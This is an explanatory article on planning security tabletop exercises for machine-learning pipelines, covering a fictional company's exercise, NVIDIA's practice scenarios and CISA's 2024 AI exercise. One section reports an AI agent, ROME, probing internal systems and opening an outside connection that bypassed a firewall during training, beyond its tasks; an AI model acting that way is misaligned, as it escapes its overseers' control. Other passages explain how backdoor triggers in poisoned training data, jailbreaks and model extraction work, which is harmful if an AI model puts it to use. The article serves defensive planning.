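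Stefan's next idea is to make the registry check files from the build runner as well. That lowers the count for the package index only from nine to eight, because the runner can still put software straight onto the inference server. Slatewell would gain more by having the runner install only from its own collection of reviewed packages instead of the public index. OpenSSF similarly advises isolating build machines and scanning outside packages for known flaws. Slatewell needs the signature check too, since without it an intruder could still go from the index through a notebook to the registry.

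These counts are rough. Removing an arrow means treating a defence as perfect. But a signature can't show whether the labels were correct when the model was trained, so a tester could sign a poisoned model in good faith. The drop in the vendor's count from six to three therefore depends on the evaluation catching bad labels, while the tracker's, from four to one, depends mainly on keeping the signing key safe. The counts also leave out how likely each breach is and give every tool equal weight, although Slatewell would much rather lose its experiment tracker than its inference server.

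### Choosing a scenario with a quick threat model

A full threat model can take two or three weeks. In *How rapid threat models inject more reality into tabletops*, Hui and Watkins (2025) of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describe a rapid version that takes two to four hours. They suggest inviting only a lead developer, someone who runs the infrastructure, someone from security and perhaps a colleague who knows the business.

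The group spends 15 to 30 minutes choosing a narrow subject, such as one application or one flow of data. For the next 60 to 90 minutes, it identifies what is most valuable, sketches how the parts connect and thinks of believable threats. In the last 30 to 60 minutes, it ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, picks the top three to five and notes possible defences. In Hui and Watkins's example, a team working on a customer loyalty website thinks of about a dozen threats and prioritises a way around the login and a stolen service account with access to the customer database.

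This is faster but less complete, and Hui and Watkins still recommend a full threat model for high-risk systems. The quick version is probably enough for choosing a tabletop scenario, because a session can only cover one or two threats.

Slatewell's group consists of Agnes, Stefan, Moira and Judith, the chief operating officer. They choose the release process as their subject and decide that the most valuable things in it are the approved model and the photographs of people's homes. Their shortlist has three scenarios:

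- A tampered package reaches the build runner.
- A model from the public hub runs malicious code on the notebook server.
- Someone uses the vendor's account to change labels.

Agnes chooses the tampered package because it is the only one of the three that could still reach the insurers with the signature check in place.

Published guides disagree about whether the people who help choose a scenario should also play. Hui and Watkins think it helps when participants understand the scenario from having helped to build it. In its handbook for exercise planners, CISA (2021) says planners should not be players. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's general guide to exercises, allows people to do both when staff are short, provided they keep the details secret. Slatewell is too small to leave out Stefan and Moira, so they will play. They know the shortlist,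 but Agnes doesn't tell them which scenario she has picked.

The scenario also needs limits. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends testing two or three critical systems or processes and their dependencies. Trying to test everything gives shallow results, and leaving out the main suppliers may make a team overconfident. Agnes's path runs from the package index through the build runner to the registry and the inference server. She includes monitoring because the problem will first show up there.

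### HackerOne's example scenarios

A team without time for a threat model could start from the five scenarios in *MLOps Under Attack* (Singh, 2025). Singh is a director at HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside researchers who look for flaws in their systems. The table places each scenario on Slatewell's whiteboard.

| HackerOne's scenario | Where it starts at Slatewell | Other tools within reach | With the signature check |
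|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw lets people use the model-serving system without logging in, exposing models and protected data | Inference server | 1 | 1 |
| An intruder on a notebook server tries to reach the systems that host production models | Notebook server | 7 | 4 |
| An employee sets up an unauthorised copy of the production service that sends data outside the company | Not on the whiteboard | Unknown | Unknown |
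| An intruder breaks out of a container (a sealed-off program) on the training machines and attacks other jobs | Training cluster | 5 | 2 |
| Attackers flood the service with requests aimed at the models that cost most to run | Inference server | None, since nobody breaks in | None |

The notebook scenario suits Slatewell because the signature check should stop the intruder before they reach production, and the players could discuss whether it would. The unauthorised copy is also useful because it would be a thirteenth tool, missing from the whiteboard, and the players would have to work out how anyone would notice it.

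None of the five starts with an outside supplier, although Singh covers tampered libraries and malicious models on Hugging Face elsewhere in the talk. At Slatewell, the two entry points with the greatest reach are both outside suppliers, so a team that used only this list would miss them.

Singh's scenarios also need rewriting before use, because most of them reveal the attack to the players at the start. A threat model follows the attacker from the beginning, but Hui and Watkins advise starting a tabletop exercise when someone detects the attack or feels its effects. For example, "An intruder is on the notebook server" could become "A data scientist's account tried to open the model registry at 3 a.m., and she says she was asleep".

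### Writing the objective and the injects

Agnes writes the objectives before the injects. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* gives the example of an imaginary city whose staff must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it, following the city's emergency plan. An evaluator could judge whether they had met that objective much more easily than one like "Improve our response to supply-chain attacks".

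Agnes sets two objectives that the note-taker will be able to judge:

- Within 65 minutes of the start, the players decide whether to take the inference server offline and agree on who has the authority to order it.
- By the end, they list every Slatewell tool that installed the tampered package.

She then writes what really happened, which the players won't see. On Friday, the build runner installed a tampered version of an image-handling library while preparing a release. The library copied the password of the runner's release account. Early on Saturday, the intruder used that account to replace the approved model with one that exaggerates damage, so that accomplices could collect on false claims.

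To turn this into injects, Agnes uses the *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, a blank form from the Massachusetts state government. The form has separate spaces for the event and for the inject, which helps her avoid telling the players more than they could know. Her third inject looks like this:

| Field | Agnes's entry |
|---|---|
| Expected time | 45 minutes after the start |
| Channel | A printed security alert |
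| Objective | Decide whether to take the inference server offline |
| Who delivers it | Agnes, as the cloud provider |
| Who receives it | Moira |
| Event | The intruder has used the release account to replace the model |
| Inject | The release account signed in at 02:14 on Saturday, when nobody had scheduled a release |
| Expected actions | Disable the account, stop all releases and find out what the account can change |
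| Expected outcome | The players realise that the signature check doesn't cover the build runner |

The expected actions also serve as a marking scheme. ENISA suggests including in them what the evaluators will look for, so the note-taker only has to record whether each action happened and when.

Riecker's *Five Guidelines for Creating Effective Disaster Exercise Injects* says an inject should come from whoever would really send that information, never from a player. It also recommends preparing spare injects to speed the exercise up or slow it down. Agnes writes one spare, an email from the labelling vendor, in case the players blame the labels.

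ENISA warns that too many injects, or injects that come too quickly, can paralyse the players. Agnes limits herself to five, at least 15 minutes apart.

| Minute | Inject | Main question | What Agnes expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A monitoring alert on Monday morning: since the weekend, the model has rated 19% of roofs as severely damaged, up from 8% | What could make the number rise? | Someone asks what has changed since Friday |
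| 25 | An insurer phones: it has paid 40 claims automatically since Saturday and wants to know whether to stop | Who can switch the service off, and what would the insurers do without it? | A decision, or a clear reason to wait |
| 45 | The cloud provider's alert about the release account | What can this account change? | Disable the account and stop all releases |
| 65 | The package index announces that it has withdrawn an image-handling library that stole passwords | Which of our tools installed it? | A list that includes the notebook server |
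| 80 | An insurer's lawyer asks whether customers' photographs have left Slatewell, and wants a reply by five o'clock | What do we know, and who approves the reply? | An honest answer, and a decision to save the logs |

CISA's handbook for planners recommends keeping about half a dozen spare questions in case the discussion runs ahead of schedule. One of Agnes's spare questions is "If Moira were on holiday, who could disable the account?"

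### The two-hour session

CISA's sample agenda lasts four hours, and the handbook allows planners to shorten it. Agnes uses two hours: 10 minutes to explain the rules, 85 minutes of play, 15 minutes for the debrief and 10 minutes to agree on the most urgent actions.

Seven people play the exercise on Tuesday 12 January 2027. Paulo, the head of security, is the incident commander. Moira, Stefan, Imran and Carys speak for their own tools, and the other two players are Judith and Bridget, the company's lawyer. Agnes is the facilitator, and a colleague from another team takes notes.

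The players misdiagnose the problem almost at once. When the monitoring alert arrives, Stefan suspects the labelling vendor. He argues that the registry accepts only signed models, so nobody can have swapped the file and the fault must lie in the data. He also remembers the vendor from the shortlist. Carys says that a new group of labellers started in December, which makes the theory more convincing. By minute 30, the players have decided to retrain the model without the latest labels and release it that evening.

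Agnes asks how the new model would reach the inference server. "Through the build runner, as usual," says Moira, and the discussion moves on.

Agnes doesn't correct them. ENISA advises facilitators to decide beforehand when to step in and when to let players struggle. If Agnes stepped in now, she wouldn't find out whether the group could correct itself.

The third inject should end the confusion, but Imran thinks the sign-in at 02:14 was probably an automatic job retrying after a failure, and the group goes back to the labels. At minute 55, Agnes uses her spare inject, a message from the vendor's manager apologising that the new labellers' first batch is late and will arrive on Wednesday. The model therefore can't have learned from those labels.

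Paulo now asks what the release account can change. Moira lists the registry and the inference server, and Stefan realizes that the signature check never applied to either. Their plan for the evening would have sent the retrained model through a system the intruder controlled.

They decide to take the inference server offline, but nobody knows who can give the order. Judith thought Paulo could, and Paulo thought he needed Judith's permission. They settle it at minute 63, two minutes before the limit, so they meet the objective.

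They fail the other one. When the notice from the package index arrives, Moira confirms that the build runner installed the library, and everyone turns to cleaning the runner. Nobody asks about the notebook server, which installs from the same index. Agnes brings up the server in the debrief, and Imran says his notebooks install that library every time they start.

The lawyer's question exposes a gap that Agnes hadn't planned for. Slatewell keeps records of the inference server's outgoing traffic for only 24 hours, so by Monday nobody could tell whether the photographs had left the server.

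### The action list

The actions have to fix real weaknesses, not the imaginary break-in. Slatewell needs a way to find out which tools have installed any given library, but it doesn't need to search for the library that Agnes made up.

CISA's handbook gives planners three to four weeks to draft a report and schedules the meeting to settle owners and deadlines for five to six weeks after the exercise. That schedule suits a large exercise with many organisations, but it would leave a known hole in Slatewell's release process for more than a month, so the players agree on urgent actions before they leave the room. ENISA recommends ranking findings by their impact, their severity and how easy they are to fix. Two of Slatewell's findings take almost no work to fix and go to the top of the list.

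| Action | Owner | Due | Evidence that it is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one person responsible for packages from the public index | Moira | 15 January 2027 | Her name is in the worksheet row |
| State in the incident plan that the head of security can take the inference server offline without asking | Judith | 15 January 2027 | The new plan is in use |
| Keep records of the inference server's outgoing traffic for 90 days | Moira | 22 January 2027 | Paulo can look up traffic from the week before |
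| Make the registry check signatures on every model, including those from the build runner | Stefan | 29 January 2027 | The registry refuses an unsigned test file from the runner |
| Keep a searchable list of the libraries on the build runner and the notebook server | Imran | 12 February 2027 | Carys picks a library and Imran finds every copy |
| Have the build runner install only from Slatewell's own collection of reviewed packages | Moira | 26 February 2027 | The runner cannot connect to the public index |
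| Run the exercise again | Agnes | 13 April 2027 | The note-taker's record of the session |

The evidence column isn't in CISA's advice, but it makes it harder to close an action just because someone says it is finished. Several entries call for a small technical test.

ENISA also separates findings about the company from findings about the exercise. Agnes's one finding about the exercise is that Stefan was quicker to blame the labels because he knew the shortlist, so next time she will use a scenario the players haven't seen on a list. She also schedules a second debrief, which ENISA calls a coldwash, for the following week, because people sometimes think of more problems after a few days.

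ENISA recommends replaying an exercise after the fixes are in place. Package reviews and signature checks should stop the tampered library at the build runner, but the package index would still reach five tools through the notebook server. Agnes plans to start the April replay with that route, which the players forgot the first time.

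## NVIDIA's seven scenarios and the areas each one crosses

The seven practice scenarios that come with NVIDIA's worksheet are each a sentence or two long, and NVIDIA calls them "maybe a little contrived". It says some seem at first to fit one part of its framework, but most "span multiple areas" on closer inspection. If that is right, a company can't rely on one team to resolve such an incident.

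One way to test the claim is to read each scenario twice, first using only the facts that NVIDIA gives, then adding a question that a player might ask and assuming an unwelcome answer. An assessment area counts only if its specialists would have to do something that the other players couldn't. NVIDIA doesn't publish an answer key, and another group might sort some scenarios differently.

### Exposed servers, files and personal data

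In one scenario, a company has put a Flask server on the internet with debugging turned on. The server runs a model that handles data covered by HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Debugging features help developers find out why a program failed, but they can include a way to run code from the browser, so a stranger who finds the server may be able to run code too. This looks like a technical vulnerability, and a security engineer can deal with it by taking the server offline.

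The problem is worse if the company also trained the model on patients' records, which NVIDIA's wording leaves open. An intruder who copied the model file could then test on their own computer whether particular patients were in the training data, and taking the server offline wouldn't stop them. A machine-learning researcher would have to estimate how much the file reveals, and the compliance officer would need that estimate to decide whom to notify.

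In another scenario, a company has left a storage bucket open to the public. The bucket holds several machine-learning files, including production models, and someone has changed some of the files. Again, the company has to do more than apply the obvious technical fix, which is to close the bucket and restore the files from a backup. It also has to find out which files changed and what has loaded them since. If one was a pickle, the engineers have to check every computer that opened it. If one was a production model, a researcher has to examine it, and an accuracy test may not be enough. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. The model passed standard evaluations, then failed in the targeted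 way after release.

In the personal data scenario, the company trained several models on a dataset containing people's personal details, and a customer is now asking about it. There is no intruder or software flaw. The company has an obvious compliance risk, but on these facts the problem doesn't fit any of the four assessment areas. A data engineer could delete the dataset, and a lawyer could write to the customer.

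Deleting the dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it, though, and the customer may ask whether anyone can extract the details from them. Foundjem and colleagues cite research that recovered personal data word for word from the language models GPT-J and GPT-3.5. Somebody would first have to list the models trained on the dataset, which is hard if nobody recorded which dataset went into which training run. A researcher would then have to test each model, and the company might have to retrain or withdraw some of them.

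### Complaints about a model's behaviour

In one scenario, someone can consistently get past a company's content filters even though their models are accurate and up to date. The likely explanation is evasion, so a machine-learning researcher should study the inputs that get through. Responsible-AI staff also have to judge how harmful the material was and who saw it, so the scenario covers two areas from the start.

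A third comes in if a player asks whether every request goes through the filter. An old version of the service, or the part that handles uploaded files, might bypass it. Even an accurate filter can't catch material it never receives, and a software engineer has to find the gap.

NVIDIA's word "consistently" does not clearly favour this explanation. A missing check fails every time, but some attacks on models are also reliable. Foundjem and colleagues describe jailbreaks (inputs that make a language model ignore its rules) that still work after developers have strengthened the model's instructions.

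It also helps to specify who the attacker is. In a hypothetical scenario from Foundjem and colleagues, a former contractor has lost access to a company's systems but remembers roughly how its text classifier works. The contractor rewords sentences and watches how the public service responds. After about 600 requests, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, has fallen by 27%. Closing the contractor's account doesn't help because the public service is open to everyone. In a replay of the attack, limiting requests and retraining the model to mask its confidence cut the attack's success rate from 27% to 4%.

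In the next scenario, a model performs worse than it should in certain regions, which looks like harm and abuse. Majumdar and colleagues observe that training datasets often underrepresent some populations. If the model has performed poorly in those regions since its release, such gaps in the data may be the whole explanation, and the responsible-AI team can ask for better data.

If the trouble began on a particular date, the players have more causes to rule out. Local conditions may have changed, or someone may have poisoned the latest data from those regions. The servers there may also be running an old version of the model, because the systems that distribute model files can leave different versions in use, as Majumdar and colleagues warn. A team that mistakes poisoning for a change in local conditions will probably retrain the model on the poisoned data.

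### Alerts from a running service

In one scenario, someone is scanning a company's internal network from the server that runs its language model. Scanning is reconnaissance, but the scenario is also a technical matter because the natural explanation is that an intruder has taken over the server. Security staff would isolate the server, change its passwords and look for how the intruder got in.

They should also ask whether a person or the model started the scan. If the model can run code, a prompt injection could have triggered the scan without the attacker logging in. There may also be no attacker. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the development of an AI agent called ROME, describes such a case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems from the model's training servers, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

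The team first suspected a misconfigured network or a break-in, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, it found that the traffic occurred while the model was using tools and running code. None of the model's tasks required this traffic. In the most striking instance, the model connected to an outside computer in a way that can bypass a firewall's checks on incoming traffic.

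The first symptom is much the same as in NVIDIA's scenario, although ROME was still in training and the scenario involves a model in use. There was no intruder, so staff who looked only for one would have missed the cause. The case doesn't fit neatly into NVIDIA's framework, because all five attacks on models need an attacker. The nearest area is harm and abuse, which doesn't need one.

In the last scenario, monitoring has detected someone sending a well-known dataset to the inference service. The correct answers for such a dataset are usually public, so the sender can measure how good the model is and where it fails, which on first reading makes this reconnaissance.

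The sender may be harmless, such as a colleague running a benchmark or a customer comparing suppliers, or may be trying to copy the model, which is called extraction. The number of requests can help tell which. In a synthetic example from Foundjem and colleagues, the copied model reached 92% of the original's accuracy after a million requests, and they report that an attack on GPT-J took about 100 million. Someone who sends 10,000 test images once is probably not copying the model, but they might be using membership inference to find out whether the company trained on that dataset. If they own the rights to it, they may take legal action.

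### How many areas each scenario crosses

| Scenario | Areas on the stated facts | Question | What an unwelcome answer adds | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug server with health data | Technical vulnerabilities | Did the company train the model on patients' records? | Model vulnerabilities | Technical, compliance, reputational |
| Personal data in a training set | None | Can anyone get the data back out of the models? | Model vulnerabilities | Compliance, reputational |
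| Open bucket with changed files | Technical vulnerabilities | Which files changed, and what has loaded them? | Model vulnerabilities | Technical, reputational |
| Content filters bypassed | Model vulnerabilities, harm and abuse | Does every request go through the filter? | Technical vulnerabilities | Technical, reputational |
| Poor performance in some regions | Harm and abuse | When did it start? | Model vulnerabilities or technical vulnerabilities | Technical, reputational |
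| Network scan from the inference server | Reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities | Did a person start the scan, or did the model? | Model vulnerabilities, or harm and abuse | Technical, compliance, reputational |
| Well-known dataset sent to the service | Reconnaissance | Who is sending it, and how many requests have they made? | Model vulnerabilities | Technical, compliance |

On the stated facts, two of the seven scenarios cross areas, the one about content filters and the one about the network scan. Four stay within one area, and the personal-data scenario falls outside every area. With the unwelcome answers, six cross areas and the personal-data scenario stays within one.

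NVIDIA's claim therefore holds only on closer inspection, as NVIDIA says. Six is also the highest count these questions allow, because it requires the worst answer to each one. The count falls if the model has always performed poorly in those regions, or if the person sending the dataset turns out to be a colleague.

A facilitator can hold back the unwelcome answer and reveal it in an inject. If the players in the bucket scenario have already asked which files changed by then, they have shown that they look beyond the first explanation.

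### Why the areas overlap

Part of the explanation is that each phase of the pipeline depends on the one before. In the scenario about regions, the mistake may have happened during data collection, but nobody notices it until the model is in use. The people who receive the complaint may never have met the people who chose the data.

Damage can also spread from one phase to another through models and data. Foundjem and colleagues discuss a flaw in MLflow that let two stored models have effectively the same name, so a later job could fetch the wrong one. The flaw was in ordinary software, but it could have the same effect as tampering with the model.

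The flaw was also hard to classify. Foundjem and colleagues used one AI model to sort software flaws by type and a second, GPT-4o, to check the first model's low-confidence labels. The first model labeled the MLflow flaw as model extraction, with 52% confidence. GPT-4o found no sign that the flaw could be used to steal a model and changed the label to poisoning. In a test on 200 flaws, the first model gave 73 low-confidence labels, and GPT-4o changed 43 of them. The changes raised the overall F1 score from 0.71 to 0.87.

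Shared credentials let an intruder cross from one area to another. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) analyzes an exercise in which Microsoft staff attacked the company's Azure machine-learning service. The attackers began with reconnaissance, reading what Microsoft had published about its models, then used valid accounts to enter the internal network. There they found the training data and the model file, which they used to prepare deceptive inputs for a successful evasion attack on the live service. Privilege tiering might have kept those accounts from reaching the model.

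Many symptoms can also have either an innocent or a hostile cause. A fall in accuracy, for example, may come from poisoning or from a change in the weather. Majumdar and colleagues point out that procedures written for ordinary computer systems may not be enough, because it can take an expert in the subject to tell whether a failure concerns security, reliability or safety. They add that monitoring often raises false alarms, so staff who have seen many of them may ignore a real one.

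Finally, the person responsible for a tool is seldom responsible for the systems or people harmed when attackers exploit it. An infrastructure engineer may be responsible for the open bucket, a data scientist for the models inside it, and a product manager for the customers who relied on those models.

NVIDIA's closing questions deal with this quite well. When asked whether a technical vulnerability caused the problem, players can confidently say yes for only two scenarios, the debug server and the open bucket. The personal data scenario doesn't require a vulnerability, and the other four don't include enough facts to tell. The next question is whether the problem affects any machine-learning process. To answer it, the engineer who closed the bucket must find out which models came from the bucket.

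NVIDIA then asks who is responsible for the models and whether those people would know if someone had changed one. Players tend to name someone and assume that person would know. In the bucket scenario, the data scientist would know only if someone had signed the original files and something checked the signatures.

### A larger sample of attacks

Seven scenarios are a small sample, and NVIDIA chose them to illustrate its own framework. People who expect problems to overlap tend to think of ones that do. A larger set of attacks that other people recorded is a fairer test. Tidjon and Khomh's study provides such a set, but it is old enough to be mainly of historical interest.

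The researchers gathered 89 attack scenarios: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about AI failures and misuse) and 14 from research papers. They also searched 854 software repositories for known flaws. When they matched the attacks to MITRE's tactics, the most common was Attack Staging, or preparing an attack on a model, with 30 cases. Impact, the damage an attack ultimately causes, had 21, and Resource Development, in which attackers acquire tools and accounts, had 15.

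The table behind these figures contains only 37 of the 89 attacks. Most of the 60 reports from the AI Incident Database didn't mention a tactic or technique that the study could match, and only eight remained after duplicates were removed. Attack staging therefore appears in about four-fifths of the attacks that Tidjon and Khomh could analyse.

Their table only partly supports NVIDIA's claim. Of the 37 attacks, 34 use more than one tactic, but several tactics can fall within the same assessment area. Only eight include Initial Access, MITRE's tactic for getting into a victim's systems. In 13 of the 14 attacks from research papers, only the model is attacked. For example, researchers prepare a misleading input and the model gets it wrong. So at least a third of the 37 attacks stay within one area, compared with one of NVIDIA's seven scenarios after the second reading. But researchers usually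 isolate one weakness on purpose, so their experiments are a poor guide to how many areas a real incident would cross.

Tidjon and Khomh also matched 12 tactics to seven phases of the pipeline by looking in MITRE's descriptions for wording that pointed to a phase, such as a mention of an inference service. All but one of the tactics apply to at least two phases, and reconnaissance is so broad that it applies to all seven. The study names testing, inference, training and data collection as the most targeted phases, but this ranking is based on the number of tactics that apply to each phase, not the number of attacks.

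The same objection applies to NVIDIA's areas. Almost any failure can harm someone, and almost any attacker gathers information first, so a generous reader could put both "harm and abuse" and "reconnaissance" in nearly every row of the table. We therefore learn little from finding an overlap between categories this broad.

Tidjon and Khomh published a follow-up with Foundjem and another colleague in December 2025. Its sample has 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. In 2022, attackers most often targeted convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition, with 11 cases. In the follow-up, transformers, the design behind most language models, led with 16 cases to 12.

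The follow-up is less reliable on tactics. It repeats the old counts of 30, 21 and 15, although the sample is different. Its table shows attack staging in 22 attacks from the AI Incident Database and research papers, and the 2022 table shows it in 12 from ATLAS. That already makes 34, more than any of the old counts. Foundjem and colleagues seem to have carried the old figures over. The paper also describes the MLflow flaw in three incompatible ways.

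Another of their tables traces individual flaws through the pipeline. One flaw starts when a developer adapts an existing model, passes through the software that stores models, and ends in a cloud storage bucket. Two security professionals checked the labels and agreed closely. But the table is weak evidence of overlap because every flaw gets an entry in each of the phase, software and infrastructure columns, so a flaw that stayed in one place would look the same as the rest.

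### When a second area needs a second team

The best reply to these objections is that the number of areas a scenario crosses matters less than whether different teams have to act. The personal data scenario stays within one area but needs a lawyer, a data engineer and a machine-learning researcher, none of whom can do the others' work. The content filter scenario crosses three areas, but if the cause is an old version of the service, one software engineer can stop the bypass in an afternoon.

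ROME shows why the first team to see a problem may need another team's records to explain it. The firewall's records showed that something was wrong on the training servers, but only the training records showed what the model was doing at the time. If separate teams had held these records and never compared them, the search for an intruder might have continued through several more training runs.

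Handling alerts faster doesn't necessarily solve this. Foundjem and colleagues tested a system that sorted alerts by predicted severity, with 16 security analysts and 412 incidents over two weeks. The average time before an analyst took action fell from 37 minutes to 28. But analysts can't tell from an alert's severity which team has the missing information, and if they see the scan earlier, they may still start by looking for an intruder.

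When players want to add an area to a worksheet row, the facilitator can ask what would go wrong if that area's specialists weren't called. If nothing would, the players can leave the area out. In the bucket scenario, the company might restore a poisoned model from its own backup if the specialists weren't called.

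## The US government's 2024 exercise: a poisoned spam filter and a false model update

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI experts met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, to talk through an imaginary attack on AI systems. The four-hour session brought together people from companies, the US government and other governments, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). It was organised by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with companies and other governments. CISA's press release listed OpenAI, IBM, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and NVIDIA among the participants. NVIDIA's red team had published its worksheet a year earlier.

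CISA did not reveal the incident at the time, though a JCDC official told Axios that it explored "threats we are seeing now". The agency has since published the scenario on its web page for the exercises, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, so any company can replay it.

CISA wanted to learn how AI incidents differ from conventional ones, and how companies and governments should work together on them. It set four objectives:

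- Explore what information people could share about an incident involving an AI system.
- Examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages.
- Find improvements to response plans, information sharing and the ability to recover.
- Assess what governments and companies each need, and can offer, when they share information.

Three of the four objectives mention sharing information, and none requires the players to find the cause of the incident. They are also much vaguer than Slatewell's, since a note-taker could hardly judge whether the players had "explored" something. Vague objectives are reasonable for a first exercise meant to gather ideas for a playbook, but a company that replays the scenario to test its own plans should write stricter ones.

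### Two attacks in 64 days

The scenario has three modules, which run from Day 1 to Day 64, and two linked attacks. In one, a company fine-tunes its spam filter (trains the existing model further) on an open dataset that someone has poisoned. The filter then lets through emails that contain a phrase the attacker chose. In the other, an attacker publishes a fake release of a chat model. The release runs hidden code that sends users' queries and the model's answers to a server the attacker controls.

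The second attack depends on the fake model giving good answers, because people would otherwise stop typing questions into it. Its users therefore have nothing to complain about. The poisoned filter is similar, since it handles almost all email correctly.

Government players join only in the third module. This fits CISA's objectives, because companies share information about incidents voluntarily and officials usually can't help until someone tells them. If officials had heard every clue from the start, the exercise couldn't have shown when a company would call them or what it could tell them by then.

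### How a hidden phrase gets an email through

A spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds spam emails that all contain the same unusual phrase and labels them as legitimate. Nothing else in these emails explains the label, so the filter learns to treat the phrase as very strong evidence that an email is legitimate.

Suppose a simplified filter adds up points for suspicious features and blocks any email with a score above zero. An unknown sender adds 2 points, a demand for urgent payment adds 2 and a shortened link adds 1, so the filter blocks an email with all three, which scores 5. If training has given the phrase a score of −8, the same email with the phrase added scores −3 and reaches the inbox. A backdoor affects modern filters in much the same way, although they don't keep a simple list of points.

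Emails without the phrase get the same scores as before, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem. Poisoned emails in the test set may even hide it. Suppose the team sets aside 1,000 emails from the dataset for testing, and 10 of them are poisoned. The filter lets all 10 through, and because they are falsely labeled legitimate, the test counts these mistakes as correct answers.

A player who suspects the filter could propose running the suspicious email through the version from before the fine-tuning. If the old version blocks the email and the new one doesn't, something in the new training data is probably the cause. An engineer could then delete one sentence at a time from the email until the new version blocks it too, which would reveal the phrase. This only works if someone kept the old version, so a facilitator could usefully ask whether anyone did.

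Blocking the phrase would stop these emails, but the dataset may contain other such phrases. The safer repair is to go back to the old filter and fine-tune it again on data the company has checked.

### The clues on NVIDIA's worksheet

The table places the main clues on NVIDIA's worksheet, assuming that the company runs the chat model on its own server.

| Clue | Tool | Location | Phase where the problem began | Who could notice |
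|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious email reaches an inbox | Spam filter | Corporate network | Data collection | The employee who receives it |
| Some spam in the training data has false labels | Open dataset | Internet | Data collection | The engineer who fine-tuned the filter |
| The chat model's supposed developer never released this version | Download site | Internet | Model deployment | The engineer who installed it |
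| Unexpected code runs when the model starts | Chat server | Development stack | Model deployment | A security analyst |
| Queries and answers go to an unknown server | Chat server | Development stack, sending to the internet | Model deployment | A network engineer |

The first row shows why the map is useful. The employee sees the email on the corporate network, but the problem began in data collection, probably weeks earlier and in another team. An email administrator who checks only the filter's settings will find nothing wrong.

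The filter is also easy to leave off the map. Slatewell's list of twelve tools has no spam filter, because Agnes asked the people who run the roof-damage pipeline and none of them runs the company's email. A filter that the company has fine-tuned is a machine-learning model with its own pipeline, and every employee relies on it. A breach there can spread to the main pipeline if a data scientist opens a malicious attachment.

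The two attacks look unrelated at first because they involve different tools and different people notice them. A completed worksheet shows that the filter's training data and the chat model both came from strangers on the internet, and that each attack began there. The players don't need the government's help to trace either source, so a team that has filled in the worksheet might suspect a link before the third module.

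That would still be a weak reason to blame one attacker, since most companies routinely take datasets and models from strangers. It would be more useful to find out how staff heard about the new release. If an email announced it, and the old filter would have blocked that email, then the first attack may have let the second one through. It would also be good evidence if the same publisher's account had released both the dataset and the model.

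CISA's page offers no after-action report, so outsiders can't tell when the real players made the connection, or whether they did.

### What the script adds to the map

A worksheet has no dates. In CISA's script, the dates alone cause trouble, because 64 days is longer than many companies keep their records. A company that deletes its traffic logs after 30 days might be able to prove that the chat model was leaking last week but not when the leak began, and so not whose queries the attacker has. Players who only look at the map are unlikely to notice this. (They may not notice during the session either. Four hours for 64 days works out at less than four minutes a day, so the facilitator has to keep reminding them how much time has passed.)

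The map also reveals too much, because once players see a row labelled "Poison Training Data", they are all thinking about poisoning. In the script, they start with an email that got past the filter. If a company receives 10,000 spam emails a day, a filter that catches 99% of them still misses about 100, so one more doesn't stand out. The players have to decide how much work a single odd email deserves, which is usually very little.

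The company also has to decide whom to tell. It could warn the site that hosts the dataset, other companies that used it, the developer whose name is on the fake release, the employees whose queries leaked, or CISA. Each warning needs a different amount of evidence. The company should probably tell employees quickly so they can stop typing secrets into the chat model. Publicly accusing a dataset's creator of poisoning it is more serious, and the lawyer will want proof.

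Waiting for certainty may be a mistake, though, because some of these calls are the quickest way to get it. The real developer can say almost at once whether it published the release, and another company that used the dataset may have a second email containing the same phrase. A team that contacts outsiders only after its investigation could spend days working out what it could have learned by phone. NVIDIA's worksheet has nowhere to record such contacts, but a team could add them to the owner column for any tool that comes from outside.

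The map's advantage is that it describes the company's real tools. CISA's players could handle both attacks perfectly and still not know whether their own employers had ever fine-tuned a model on an open dataset. A sensible way to combine the map with the exercise is to fill in the worksheet first, find a row that resembles the spam filter's, and rewrite the script around that tool. At Slatewell, the obvious choice is a public dataset of roof photographs in which every picture with a certain mark is mislabeled.

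### The playbook and the second exercise

Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) reported that CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook by the end of 2024 and to hold a second exercise. CISA originally planned to test the playbook after releasing it, but instead tested a draft at the second exercise, with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI. This order was better because the players could still change the text. CISA hasn't published the scenario for the second exercise.

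The playbook came out on 14 January 2025. Its title had changed from "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" to "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook". CISA credited about 150 specialists with helping to develop it, named Microsoft and Scale AI as hosts of the exercises, and promised regular updates. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook explains how companies that provide, develop or adopt AI can voluntarily share information with the agency and its partners, and which categories are useful to share.

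It therefore deals with the decision that the worksheet leaves out, but only for companies that want to call. *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by a former official of the Department of Homeland Security and US Cyber Command, argues that the playbook will succeed only if companies and the government trust each other. Trust matters in this scenario because a company that reports the leaking chat model has to admit that it installed a fake, possibly before it knows whose data it lost.

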